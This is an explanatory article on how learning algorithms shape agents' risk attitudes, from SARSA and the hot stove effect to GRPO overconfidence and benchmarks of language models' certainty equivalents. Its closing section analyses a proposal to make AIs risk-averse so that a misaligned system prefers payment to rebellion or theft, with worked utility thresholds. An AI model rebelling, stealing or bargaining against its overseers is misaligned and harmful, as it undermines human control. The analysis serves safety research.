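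Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

and Q-learning uses

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor (1 in this example) and s′ is the next situation. The learning rate α is the share of the error that the algorithm corrects at each step. The rules differ only in how they value the next situation. SARSA uses the estimate for the action a′ that the agent takes next, even if that action is random. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the available actions, whichever one the agent takes.

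Suppose the agent steps onto an edge square six steps from the goal. The best action there is worth −6. Stepping off the cliff is worth −113, which is 100 points for the fall and 13 for the walk from the start. Q-learning values the square at −6. Under SARSA, the next action is a random step off the cliff 2.5% of the time, so the square is worth about

0.975 × (−6) + 0.025 × (−113) ≈ −8.7

if we treat the other random moves as harmless. Each edge square therefore costs about 2.7 points more under SARSA, or 27 points for all ten, while the detour along the top row costs only 4. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning learns the path along the edge, and because the agent still makes random moves, it sometimes falls and earns less during training than the SARSA agent.

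Neither agent has an attitude to risk. The moves in this grid always succeed, so the edge is safe for an agent that never moves at random. Q-learning finds the best path for that agent, while SARSA searches for the best path for an agent that sometimes moves at random.

If the designer gradually phases out the random moves, both algorithms eventually learn the path along the edge. Walking one row further from the edge adds two steps, which by the same rough arithmetic is worthwhile only while more than about 0.75% of moves are random.

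David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook section *On-Policy Learning* shows such a switch in another small environment. Going up from the first square is best for an agent that makes no random moves, but it leads towards a square where a random move is very dangerous.

| Algorithm | Value of going right | Value of going up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 | Up |
| SARSA, 10% random actions | 13.04 | 13.95 | Up |
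| SARSA, 20% random actions | 9.27 | 7.90 | Right |

The same difference could affect how an agent treats a locked door. In the earlier example, a hero with 3 health points hit the wall with one kick in ten and had a 15% chance of dying before the door opened. If the stray kicks are random exploration, SARSA's value for the door includes that 15% risk, while Q-learning's value assumes every kick is well aimed. With a heavy penalty for death and a break-even risk of 5.1%, the SARSA agent should leave the door alone and the Q-learning agent should kick it.

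### Bad luck that the learner never corrects

A learner that stops trying an option stops getting information about it, so if it stopped because of bad luck, its estimate stays too low. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then won't jump on a cold one either (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*). James March simulated the process in 1996. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argue that it can make people and organisations look risk-averse when they have only learned from their own successes and failures.

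Suppose a learner can choose between two corridors, one that always brings 10 points and one that brings 0 or 20 with equal chance. It starts with the uncertain corridor and stays as long as its average there is at least 10. Half of such learners get 0 on the first try, leave and never return, so their estimate for that corridor stays at 0. The others get 20 and carry on, and their estimates fall towards 10 as more results come in. The learner therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates.

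Most of the lucky learners eventually leave too, because a run of bad results takes their average below 10. After 10 rounds, about 25% of learners still use the uncertain corridor, compared with 8% after 100 rounds and 2.5% after 1,000.

Leaving the uncertain corridor doesn't lower the learners' average reward here, since both corridors are worth 10 on average. But if the uncertain corridor gives 0 or 24, for an average of 12, half the learners still leave it after the first round, and 62.5% have left after three, although they would have done better by staying.

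The bias appears even if the learner only samples an option less after a bad start, without giving it up completely. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner draws two payoffs from an option with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. Across many learners, the mean of the final averages is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero. A bad start affects the final average more than a good one because fewer draws follow it. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias grows to −0.705, so the effect is strongest for the most variable options. It shrinks as the learner collects more data.

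Careful statistics only partly solve the problem. Denrell also considers learners that start with accurate prior beliefs and update them by the rules of probability. Their estimates are right on average, but if good early results lead learners to sample the option more, most of them still underestimate it.

### Why epsilon-greedy learning avoids variable actions

Epsilon-greedy agents keep trying every action, so we might expect them to escape the effect. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove that they can still become completely averse to risk. Their theorem covers an agent that estimates each action by the plain average of its past payoffs. It has three conditions:

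- The share of random choices shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring altogether.
- One action has a fixed payoff, and no other action is better on average.
- The payoffs of all the other actions vary continuously and symmetrically around their averages. (The proof also works for payoffs of +1 or −1 with equal chance.)

Under these conditions, the chance that the agent picks the fixed action approaches one, even if another action has exactly the same average.

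To see why, suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0, the variable one gives +1 or −1, and 10% of choices are random. While the agent's total reward from the variable action is above zero, it picks that action in 95% of rounds, so the total changes quickly and soon returns to zero. Once the total is below zero, the agent picks the action in only 5% of rounds, so the total can stay negative for a very long time. If we treat the total as a random walk that slows down below zero, it is positive about 19% of the time in the long run. The agent then picks the variable action in about 22% of rounds, whereas an agent that is risk-neutral by Haupt and Narayanan's definition would pick it in 50%. If only 1% of choices are random, the agent picks the variable action in about 7% of rounds.

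The variable action may even be the better one. In one of their simulations, the safe action gave a reward of 0 and the variable one gave between −1 and 1.2, or 0.1 on average. The agent would eventually learn to prefer the variable action, but only after favouring the safe one for a long time. A researcher who stopped the training early would see an agent that gives up reward to avoid risk.

Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections. The first divides each payoff by the square root of the chance that the agent would pick that action. A payoff from an action with a 5% chance then counts about 4.5 times as much, and one from an action with a 95% chance counts almost normally. When the total is below zero, it now moves rarely but in large steps, which balances the frequent small steps above zero. The proof covers two actions whose payoffs average zero, one of them with a fixed payoff, and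 requires that exploration shrink more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. In simulations, the correction failed when exploration shrank faster or when there were three actions.

Removing the bias from an agent's estimates doesn't necessarily remove it from the agent's behaviour. Dividing by the chance itself makes the estimate of the payoff unbiased, but Haupt and Narayanan found that the agent then becomes risk-seeking. In the example with 10% random choices, a payoff from the disfavoured action would count 20 times, and the agent would pick the variable action in about 78% of rounds.

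Their second correction adds a bonus to actions that the agent has rarely tried:

ρ√(log t / N)

N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and ρ scales the bonus. After 1,000 rounds with ρ = 2, an action with 10 tries gets a bonus of 1.66, and one with 990 tries gets 0.17, so a few bad results can no longer keep the agent away from an action for long. The bonus works for any number of equally good actions, as long as ρ is large enough.

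### Cautious bees

A fast learner is especially prone to the hot stove effect, because it gives so much weight to its latest result. Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, showed this with simulated bees that collected nectar from blue and yellow flowers, each bee controlled by a small neural network. The learning rules evolved over 500 generations, and the bees that gathered the most nectar tended to have the most offspring. The better flower changed colour partway through each bee's life, so a bee had to learn quickly.

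Five of the ten evolutionary runs produced bees that learned from reward. Two hundred of these bees then chose between a flower that always held 0.5 microlitres of nectar and one that held 1 microlitre half the time and nothing otherwise. The bees clearly preferred the constant flower, although both gave the same amount on average.

In the original runs, the constant flower was also the richer one, so the bees might have evolved to like constancy. To rule this out, the researchers evolved new bees among flowers that never varied, one kind holding 0.8 microlitres and the other 0.3. These bees also avoided variable flowers, even though they had never met one before.

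The learning rates that evolved were around 0.8. If a bee with this learning rate expects 0.5 microlitres from the variable flower and finds it empty, its estimate drops to 0.1. It then visits the constant flower, which doesn't change that estimate. A later visit that finds nectar can raise the estimate to 0.82, but the next empty flower lowers it to 0.16. Niv and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about how the bee chooses, that it visits the variable flower less than half the time at any learning rate above zero, and less often the faster it learns. The bees therefore avoided risk as a side effect of learning rules that helped them keep up with a changing environment.

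This caution can become costly when the risky option is better. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and colleagues (2022) consider a safe option that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner has a learning rate α and a parameter β that sets how strongly it favours the option with the higher estimate. In the long run, it prefers the worse, safe option if

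α(β + 1) > 2

With β = 4, a learner with a learning rate of 0.5 reaches 2.5 and plays safe, while one with a rate of 0.2 reaches only 1 and learns to take the risk. Lowering β, which makes choices more random, has the same effect as slowing learning. Denrell and March had noted that such remedies also make the learner stay longer with options that really are bad.

### Biases that favour danger

Simulations of other simple learning rules in *Learning to deal with risk* also produced risk-averse choices on average. But some ordinary algorithms favour variable actions by accident, and a designer can deliberately steer learning toward or away from risk by weighting good and bad surprises differently, as Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) did in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*.

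Q-learning can overestimate the value of an action because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates. In an example by Sutton and Barto, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0, while going left leads to a choice among many actions whose rewards average −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. If there are ten such actions and the agent has tried each once, the highest reward will be about 1.4 on average. Q-learning uses this as the value of going left, so at first it goes left far too often. This error is called maximisation bias. The usual remedy is to keep two separate estimates of each action's value, using one to pick the best action and the other to value it.

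Rare disasters can also mislead a learner. Suppose an action gains 1 point 99% of the time and otherwise loses 99, so it averages 0. After 20 tries, 82% of learners will have seen only gains and will overestimate the action. In the simulations in *Experiential Learning, Competitive Selection, and Downside Risk*, learning from experience led in the long run to a weak preference for options with this kind of risk.

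This explanation is more plausible for agents with little experience than for the NetHack agents. A fatal kick is also a rare disaster, but each agent took a billion steps, and a disaster that happens once in 100 tries would have happened many times during training.

### What this means for the NetHack agents

IMPALA, which trained the NetHack agents, is a policy-gradient method. Such methods directly adjust action probabilities to raise the average return. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore describes ordinary policy-gradient methods as risk-neutral.

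For a choice between a risky and a safe action, the average push towards the risky one is proportional to

p(1 − p)(μᵣ − μₛ)

where p is the current probability of the risky action, and μᵣ and μₛ are the average returns of the risky and the safe action. If the averages are equal, the push is zero, however variable the risky action is. If the risky action is better, the push favours it at every value of p between 0 and 1. So there is no built-in pull towards safety like the one in epsilon-greedy learning.

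A mild form of the hot stove effect remains, because the push becomes very weak when p is small. At p = 1% it is only a twenty-fifth as strong as at p = 50%. If early accidents have reduced the probability of kicking to 1%, the agent should still recover on average, but training may end before it does.

The lesson from SARSA applies more directly. In the actor-critic methods that *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the value of a situation is an average over the actions the current policy would take, including its random ones. IMPALA belongs to the same family, so its agents should keep their distance from dangers they might stumble into and move closer as their policies become less random. (The match is only approximate, because IMPALA learns from slightly outdated records and limits how strongly it corrects for this.)

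Both effects would have discouraged kicking early in training, so they can't explain why the agents learned it. They are more useful for explaining why an agent wrongly avoids a dangerous action, for instance if it searches a closed room for 176 turns when kicking a door a few times would be better.

### Language models and the size of a surprise

Much recent training of language models on reasoning tasks uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. The model answers the same prompt several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division can change how much risk the model learns to take.

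In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so an honest forecast earns the highest average reward. They compared GRPO with GRPO without the division, PPO, and RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others.

The first experiment used artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a known true probability. GRPO predicted 99% whenever the true probability was above 50%, and 1% whenever it was below. The three alternatives had average errors of 0.5 percentage points or less, compared with 24 for GRPO. In a second experiment, a language model with four billion parameters predicted the results of gene experiments. Its errors were 29 points with GRPO and at most 4 with the other methods.

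We can see the cause in a category with a true probability of 70%. Suppose the model's forecasts are all close to 70%. When the outcome is yes, raising the forecast slightly improves the reward at a rate of 1/0.7. When the outcome is no, it reduces the reward at a rate of 1/0.3. Since yes occurs 70% of the time and no 30%, the two pushes cancel:

0.7 × (1/0.7) − 0.3 × (1/0.3) = 0

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the upward and downward pushes about equally large. The upward push then outweighs the downward one by 0.7 to 0.3, so the forecast rises. As it rises, the rewards spread even more widely when the outcome is no, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence further.

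The resulting behaviour looks reckless. A forecast of 99% gets a reward of −0.01 when the outcome is yes and −4.6 when it is no, which averages −1.39. The honest forecast of 70% gets −0.36 and −1.20 respectively, which averages −0.61. The model trained with GRPO thus makes a forecast whose rewards have a wider spread and a lower average, although its reward favours the honest forecast.

The division could have a similar effect on a choice between actions. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing in a group of two preserves only which attempt did better. Suppose a safe action always earns 1 point, and a dangerous one earns 2 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses 18, for an average of 0. The dangerous action scores higher in nine comparisons out of ten, so GRPO would reinforce it even though it is worse on average. GRPO would still favour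 the dangerous action in groups of eight, with four attempts of each kind, because about two thirds of such groups contain no 18-point loss.

The bias reverses for rare gains. An action that earns 20 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise averages 2 points, but it scores lower than the safe action in nine comparisons out of ten. GRPO with groups of two would teach the model to avoid it.

When rewards only mark an answer as right or wrong, the division matters less for risk. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, for large groups, the division makes training raise 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. This quantity increases with p, so a method that succeeds more often on a given task is still the better one. The division does, however, give more weight to very easy and very hard tasks.

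The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, with or without the division. If 5% of attempts at a task succeed, this happens in 66% of groups of eight. A model could therefore be slow to learn a dangerous action that rarely works at first, much like the NetHack beginners at their locked doors.

### A test with a known answer

Bereket and Leskovec could identify the algorithm as the cause because they kept the reward fixed, changed one term in the algorithm and knew the right answer in advance. A researcher could test door-kicking the same way, using a small grid with known odds for every kick. The researcher could then compute the exact best policy by working back from the end, as in the coin game.

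The researcher could set the chances of success as in the earlier example, where the break-even risk was 62.5% without a penalty for death, and build doors with risks from 5% to 95%. They could then train agents on the same reward with different algorithms and record the highest risk each agent accepts. An agent that stops kicking at about 62% is following the incentive in the reward. If another agent stops at 40%, the reward can't explain the difference.

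The researcher should also compute the best policy for an agent that keeps making random moves at the rate used in training. If a SARSA agent matches that policy, its caution comes from its own random moves, and it should accept more risk as they are reduced. If the agent is more cautious than that policy, the hot stove effect is a likely cause. To check, the researcher could force the agent to kick the avoided doors a few hundred times and let it learn from the results. The agent should then stop avoiding doors it had avoided only because of early bad luck, and keep avoiding those where the odds justify it.

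The researcher can also check by changing the reward. If they add a penalty for death, every agent that responds to the reward should become more cautious. They should run each algorithm several times from different random starting points, because otherwise a single unlucky run could look like a bias.

Exact predictions can also work for large models. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* computes the mix of answers a model should settle on when it earns a bonus for variety. Dividing by the standard deviation moved the predicted mix by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trained language models with nine billion parameters ended up within 0.01 of the prediction, so a shift caused by the algorithm would have been easy to detect.

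## Testing whether the agent has a risk preference

An agent that accepts exactly the risks its reward justifies may have learned to weigh the danger each time, to kick whenever it sees a door, or to favour gambles in general. All three policies can produce the same kicks in training, but they lead to different behaviour when the reward, the danger or the setting changes.

### Three explanations for the same kick

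Instrumental risk-taking means accepting a danger only because doing so raises the expected return. The learning algorithm pushes the agent towards higher expected return, so this explanation needs no extra assumption. If it is correct, the agent should kick less when the hero is badly hurt and has another way to the stairs.

The kick could also be a habit. The network may have linked the symbol for a door to the kick action without representing the harm a kick can do. This would have worked well enough in training. In the earlier example, a hero with 12 health points should kick even under a heavy penalty for death, so an agent that kicks every locked door would rarely go wrong.

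An agent has a learned risk preference if training has given it a stable attitude to the spread of returns, and it shows that attitude in new situations. An agent that has often gained from gambling on doors, fights and unknown corridors might have learned one general tendency to gamble instead of a separate rule for each. Language models could acquire such a tendency more easily, because their training text describes many bold and cautious people.

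| What changes | Instrumental risk-taking | Habit | Preference for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost health now reduces the reward, and the agent retrains | Kicks only where this still raises the average return | Kicks as before at first, then gradually less | Kicks less, but still takes some gambles that lower the average return |
| Kicks become deadlier, and the agent can observe this | Stops at the break-even risk | Keeps kicking | Stops somewhere above the break-even risk |
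| A locked door plainly leads nowhere | Ignores it | Kicks it | Ignores it, because there is nothing to win |
| There are no doors, but a narrow bridge crosses lava | Crosses if this has the higher average return | Shows no particular tendency | Crosses even if a safer path has a slightly higher average return |

The predictions for a risk preference hold only where at least three different returns are possible, so they don't apply to the staircase task. An agent may also combine these policies, for instance by kicking doors out of habit but weighing up each fight.

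### Certainty equivalent and risk premium

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that an agent values as much as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent. This is how much the agent would give up, on average, to avoid the uncertainty.

A coin flip for $100 or nothing pays $50 on average. If an agent prefers the flip to a sure $37 but prefers a sure $39 to the flip, its certainty equivalent is about $38 and its risk premium is about $12. A risk-neutral agent has a certainty equivalent of $50 and a premium of zero. A risk-seeking agent might not give up the flip for less than $60, which makes its premium −$10.

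Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, calculate the $38 for an agent with a particular utility function, which is a formula for how much the agent values each amount x:

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

The larger α is, the more cautious the agent. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the premium for a given gamble doesn't depend on how much the agent already has. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is

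−(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)]

With α = 0.01, the average inside the brackets is 0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5 × e⁰, or 0.684, and −100 × ln 0.684 is about 38. This agent would still take some gambles, such as a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

The premium depends heavily on the size of the gamble. For a coin flip between $20 and nothing, the same agent has a certainty equivalent of $9.50, so the premium falls from 24% of the average to 5%. A test with small gambles can therefore fail to reveal risk aversion that would matter greatly with large ones.

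### Why the staircase task can't reveal a preference

As noted earlier, attitudes to risk shouldn't matter in the staircase task, because the agent gets either 100 points or nothing, apart from tiny deductions. To see why, suppose an action leads to the stairs with probability p, and the agent values returns by any utility function u. The action's expected utility is

p × u(100) + (1 − p) × u(0) = u(0) + p[u(100) − u(0)]

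As long as the agent prefers 100 points to nothing, the bracket is positive, so the best action is the one with the highest p. Say a kick leads to the stairs 80% of the time and a detour 70%. An agent that values returns by their square root, which makes it cautious, compares 8 with 7. A risk-neutral agent compares 80 with 70, and an agent that squares its returns, which makes it bold, compares 8,000 with 7,000. All three should kick. The reward couldn't have taught the agents one attitude to risk over another, because agents with any of these attitudes earn the same in this task.

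With a discount factor of 0.999, the cautious agent should accept at most a 1% risk of death to save 20 steps, compared with 2% for the risk-neutral agent and 3.9% for the bold one. But an observer can't infer an agent's attitude to risk from these differences either. Since √(0.999ⁿ) is about 0.9995ⁿ, the cautious agent behaves just like a risk-neutral agent with a discount factor of 0.9995. In this task, any attitude to risk has the same effect as some other way of discounting late arrivals, so a cautious agent looks the same as a more patient one.

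The same problem arises when a language model is trained with a reward for correct answers only. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also points out that this reward encourages guessing. A wrong answer and no answer both earn nothing, so a cautious model should guess as readily as a bold one.

Adding a third level of return lets a researcher tell the attitudes apart. Suppose the agent can choose between 50 points for certain and a gamble that pays either 100 points or nothing, and the researcher raises the chance of winning until the agent switches to the gamble. A risk-neutral agent switches at 50%. A risk-averse agent with α = 0.01 per point switches at 62%, and an equally strong risk-seeker switches at 38%.

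Reward clipping would spoil this test. The clipping that Küttler and colleagues used turns 50 points into 0.46 and 100 points into 0.76, so an agent that maximises its clipped reward switches at 61% and looks almost exactly like the risk-averse agent. Using 5 and 10 points removes the distortion, but then the risk-averse agent switches at 51%, which is hard to tell from neutral. A better option is to keep the large amounts and deliver them in instalments of 5 points, which clipping barely affects.

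### How to run the test

The researcher could start with three corridors that all average 10 points. One always gives 10, another gives 5 or 15 with equal probability, and the last gives 0 or 20 with equal probability. The corridors should be equally long so that discounting can't influence the choice. A risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer any of them, so an accident of training could determine its choice. The researcher should therefore also vary the guaranteed reward from 5 to 15 points and record the value at which the agent switches between the guaranteed corridor and a risky one, which is the risky corridor's certainty equivalent.

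The agent has to learn what rewards the corridors give, which is difficult to teach without also training its attitude to risk. If an algorithm that maximises average return trains the agent to choose between sure rewards and gambles, the agent will learn to be risk-neutral about them. One solution is to let the agent choose only between sure rewards during training, so that it learns to prefer more points, and to show it each gamble on its own. The test is then the first time it chooses between a sure reward and a gamble.

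Next, the researcher could take away points for each health point lost. Changing this penalty without retraining the NetHack agents wouldn't help distinguish the three explanations, because the agents don't observe the reward and would keep kicking under all three. To test a new penalty without retraining, the researcher would have to train new agents with many different penalties, showing the current one on the screen, and then show them a penalty they had never seen.

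With retraining, we can calculate the penalty for lost health at which a risk-neutral agent should stop kicking. In the earlier example, a healthy hero needs about 2.8 kicks to open the door, and one kick in ten hits the wall and takes away 3 health points on average, so the hero loses an average of 0.83 health points per door. If getting through the door raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%, it adds 50 points to the average return, so kicking is worthwhile up to a penalty of about 60 points per health point. (This ignores clipping and the small chance of death.) An agent that still kicks at a penalty of 90 may be risk-seeking, or it may not have unlearned the habit yet. Further training should remove a habit, but it would also weaken a preference that lowers the average return, so the early stages of retraining are the most informative.

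A researcher could test for habit more directly by using doors that lead nowhere. The stairs would be in plain view and a locked closet would be visibly empty, so kicking the closet door could only hurt the hero. An agent that has met such closets in training and still kicks their doors is probably responding to the door symbol rather than to what the kick can achieve.

Finally, researchers should test the agent with dangers that look nothing like doors. For language-model agents, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) lists nine settings for testing risk aversion, including allocating a computing budget, scheduling, and advising an investor. In a cybersecurity exercise, the agent chooses between a safe method with a modest payoff and a riskier method that has a higher average payoff but could trigger detection or fail catastrophically. The strongest evidence for a risk preference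 would be a premium measured in one setting that predicts the agent's choices in the others. If the premium disappears outside the corridors, the agent has learned something specific to corridors rather than a general attitude to risk.

### When lack of skill looks like a taste for risk

An agent that misjudges the odds can appear to like danger. Suppose the break-even risk is 20% and a kick has a 30% chance of killing the hero, but the network's estimates imply only 5%. Kicking would be the right choice if those estimates were correct, but an observer who knows only the real odds would call the agent reckless.

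To check whether the agent is too optimistic, the researcher could save the game in front of the door, run the agent from there many times, and compare the average result with the network's value estimate. If the network estimates 70 points and the runs average 50, the agent is overestimating the outcome and may have no preference for risk at all.

The researcher should also include choices that no attitude to risk could justify, such as a corridor that gives 0 or 8 points next to one that always gives 10. If the agent picks the worse corridor 15% of the time, a similar share of its other gambles may be mistakes.

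### Agents with a built-in attitude

In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues built each agent's attitude to risk into the learning rule, so they knew what that attitude should be. They trained five agents, setting a parameter β to −1 and −0.5 for risk aversion, 0 for neutrality, and 0.5 and 1 for risk-seeking.

In each episode, the agent chose 20 times between two options. One always gave the same reward, while the other's rewards varied around an average with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The researchers drew new values for the fixed reward and the average in every episode and randomised the positions of the two options. The agent therefore had to learn which option was which by trying them, and its network had a memory so that it could do this. The researchers examined the agent's choice in the last round for many combinations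 of rewards.

The point at which the agents were indifferent mostly moved in the intended direction. The risk-averse agents gave up some average payment for certainty, and the risk-seeking agents gave up some to gamble. For a single payment of this kind, the certainty equivalent that the rule aims for is

μ + β/(2ρ)

where μ is the average and ρ is 1 divided by the variance, here 2. With β = −1, a variable option that averages 0.5 is worth only 0.25. With β = 1, it is worth 0.75.

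The agents didn't follow the theory exactly. The risk-averse agents chose almost at random over a large range of payments, and Delétang and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The agent meant to be risk-neutral was slightly risk-averse, which they attribute to noisy exploration during training. A researcher who finds a small risk premium in another agent should therefore train a risk-neutral one by the same method for comparison.

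These agents faced new payments in every episode, so they weren't repeating memorised choices. But every episode was the same kind of task, so the experiment doesn't show that their attitudes would carry over to a different one. In another experiment in the paper, agents crossed a grid with water in it while a strong wind pushed them in random directions half the time. The risk-averse agents took the longest path away from the water. The researchers then switched the wind off, which made the short path safe, and the differences between the agents' paths became even clearer. The agents' input showed only the board, so they couldn't tell that the wind had stopped. This result alone doesn't show whether they were acting on a trained attitude to risk or out of habit.

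### Do language models have consistent risk attitudes?

Researchers can describe a new gamble to a language model in words, so they don't have to retrain it for every test. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models three tasks: steering a drone in wind, sorting emergency patients and investing money. Each model first rated the danger and then decided how boldly to act. Sun and colleagues compared decisions made at the same danger rating, so a model didn't count as bolder just because it rated the danger lower.

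The medical and investment tasks ranked the six models in the same order of boldness, which would happen by chance one time in 720. The drone task fit less well because xAI's Grok 4 was the boldest model there but the most cautious in the other two. Without Grok 4, the order was the same in all three tasks. This is some evidence of a general attitude to risk, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers excluded one of only six models after seeing the results. How strongly a model reacted to increasing danger also varied between tasks.

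Other tests have found less consistency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that all twelve models in an investment task were risk-averse, to different degrees. The models turned down options that were worse in every respect, so they weren't choosing at random. But their preferences changed with the experimental prompt in ways that stable preferences should not.

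Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured certainty equivalents directly in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. In their basic test, a model chooses between a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5, because it prefers the flip to a sure 9 tokens but typically takes a sure 10, which equals the flip's expected value. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. The newer models were also less sensitive to the wording of the question.

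However, a score of 9.5 doesn't prove that an agent is risk-neutral, because the agent with α = 0.01 that would accept $38 for a $100 coin flip would get the same score if its α applied per token. The models were more cautious with larger gambles. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral when the average payoff was $10, but its risk premium was about 8% when the average was $10 million. The premium for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose from about 5% to 15%, which means it would accept a sure $8.5 million in place of a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million.

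Some models' attitudes also depended on who would receive the tokens. Opus 5 scored 9.10 when choosing for itself, 9.48 for another AI and 7.98 for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.50 in all three cases. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, while most other models stayed close to neutral in nearly all of them. Its answers also varied the most when the experimenters repeated or reworded a question. (One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable, but the figures show the opposite.)

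One of those scenarios shows how easily we can mistake other motives for risk aversion. Opus 5 could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10. It chose the guaranteed 14, although the gamble averages 45. It wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake and regarded human oversight as useful for catching its errors. If so, the choice is weak evidence of its attitude to risk, because it didn't see more independence as a gain. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how the model decided.

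The trend towards neutrality may result from how developers train models to reason. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and found that reasoning models came close to maximising the average payoff, whether the question described gains or losses. Conversational models were less consistent, and their choices changed with the framing. Comparisons of related open models suggested that training for mathematical reasoning was a key factor. Developers often use reinforcement learning for this training, but they also use other methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

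A model that changes its behaviour when the stakes change may just be responding to incentives. In the poker-like games of *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude and DeepSeek models seemed to grow more cautious, entering fewer hands when the experimenters reduced their chips. But a player with few chips and many hands left has a good reason to protect its chips, as in the budget model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues. These researchers also tried their coin game on language models.

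### Does it help to speak of preferences?

A critic could object that preferences add nothing to the description of an agent, because its policy already determines what it does in every situation. On this view, calling an agent that kicks doors "risk-seeking" only relabels its behavior.

The objection is right about behaviour we have already seen, but a preference becomes useful when it predicts new choices. If an agent's choices about one coin flip show that its α is 0.01, the formula predicts its certainty equivalent for every other gamble. We can check those predictions, which we couldn't do if "risk-averse" only summarised past choices.

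Utility functions predict some models' choices poorly. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many kinds of utility function to models' choices between lotteries and tested them on new lotteries. The best function predicted 94% of choices by the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, 70% by the version without that training, and only 60% by a version trained to reason. Random guessing would get about 50%. Utility functions are therefore useful for describing the instruction-tuned model but of little use for describing the one trained to reason.

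Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models have become risk-neutral and stable because they calculate the average payoff and follow it, not because they have a neutral risk preference. Older models were closer to neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. They usually calculated the average correctly even without this help, but more often departed from it because of the story. Among answers that followed the average, the share that ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

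If they are right, "calculates the average" is a better description than "is risk-neutral", because it also lets us predict when choices will stop being risk-neutral. But it can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol became more cautious as the sums grew. The critic has the stronger case on the NetHack agents, because Küttler and colleagues report nothing from which we could estimate a risk premium, and the reward is enough to explain the kicks.

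### Proposals to make AI systems risk-averse

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that companies deliberately train AI systems to be risk-averse, valuing each additional unit of money or computing power less than the last. This would be a safeguard in case a system has goals its developers didn't intend. Such a system might have to choose between working for a modest payment and rebelling for a chance of taking everything. Unlike the staircase task, this choice has three levels of return (from a failed rebellion, the payment and a successful rebellion), so the system's attitude to risk can affect what it chooses.

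Suppose the system thinks that a rebellion would succeed half the time and otherwise leave it with nothing. If it is risk-neutral, its developers would have to offer it more than half of everything. Now suppose it has α = 0.01 per dollar and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans would keep a promise to pay it x dollars. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of unlimited wealth at 1, it should cooperate if

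0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This is true for any payment above about $393. If the system thinks the promise has a 60% chance of being kept, $180 is enough. Spread over time, the payment could be as little as 10 cents a day. But no payment is enough if the system thinks a successful rebellion is more likely than getting paid, so the proposal doesn't cover systems that are nearly certain their rebellion would succeed.

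Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because the system may prefer stealing if it is more likely to succeed than cooperating. Suppose the system can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With a risk-aversion coefficient of α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09, so the system cooperates. With α = 0.10, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 and stealing 0.63, so it steals. Developers therefore need to aim for moderate risk aversion, although Forethought considers the acceptable range wide.

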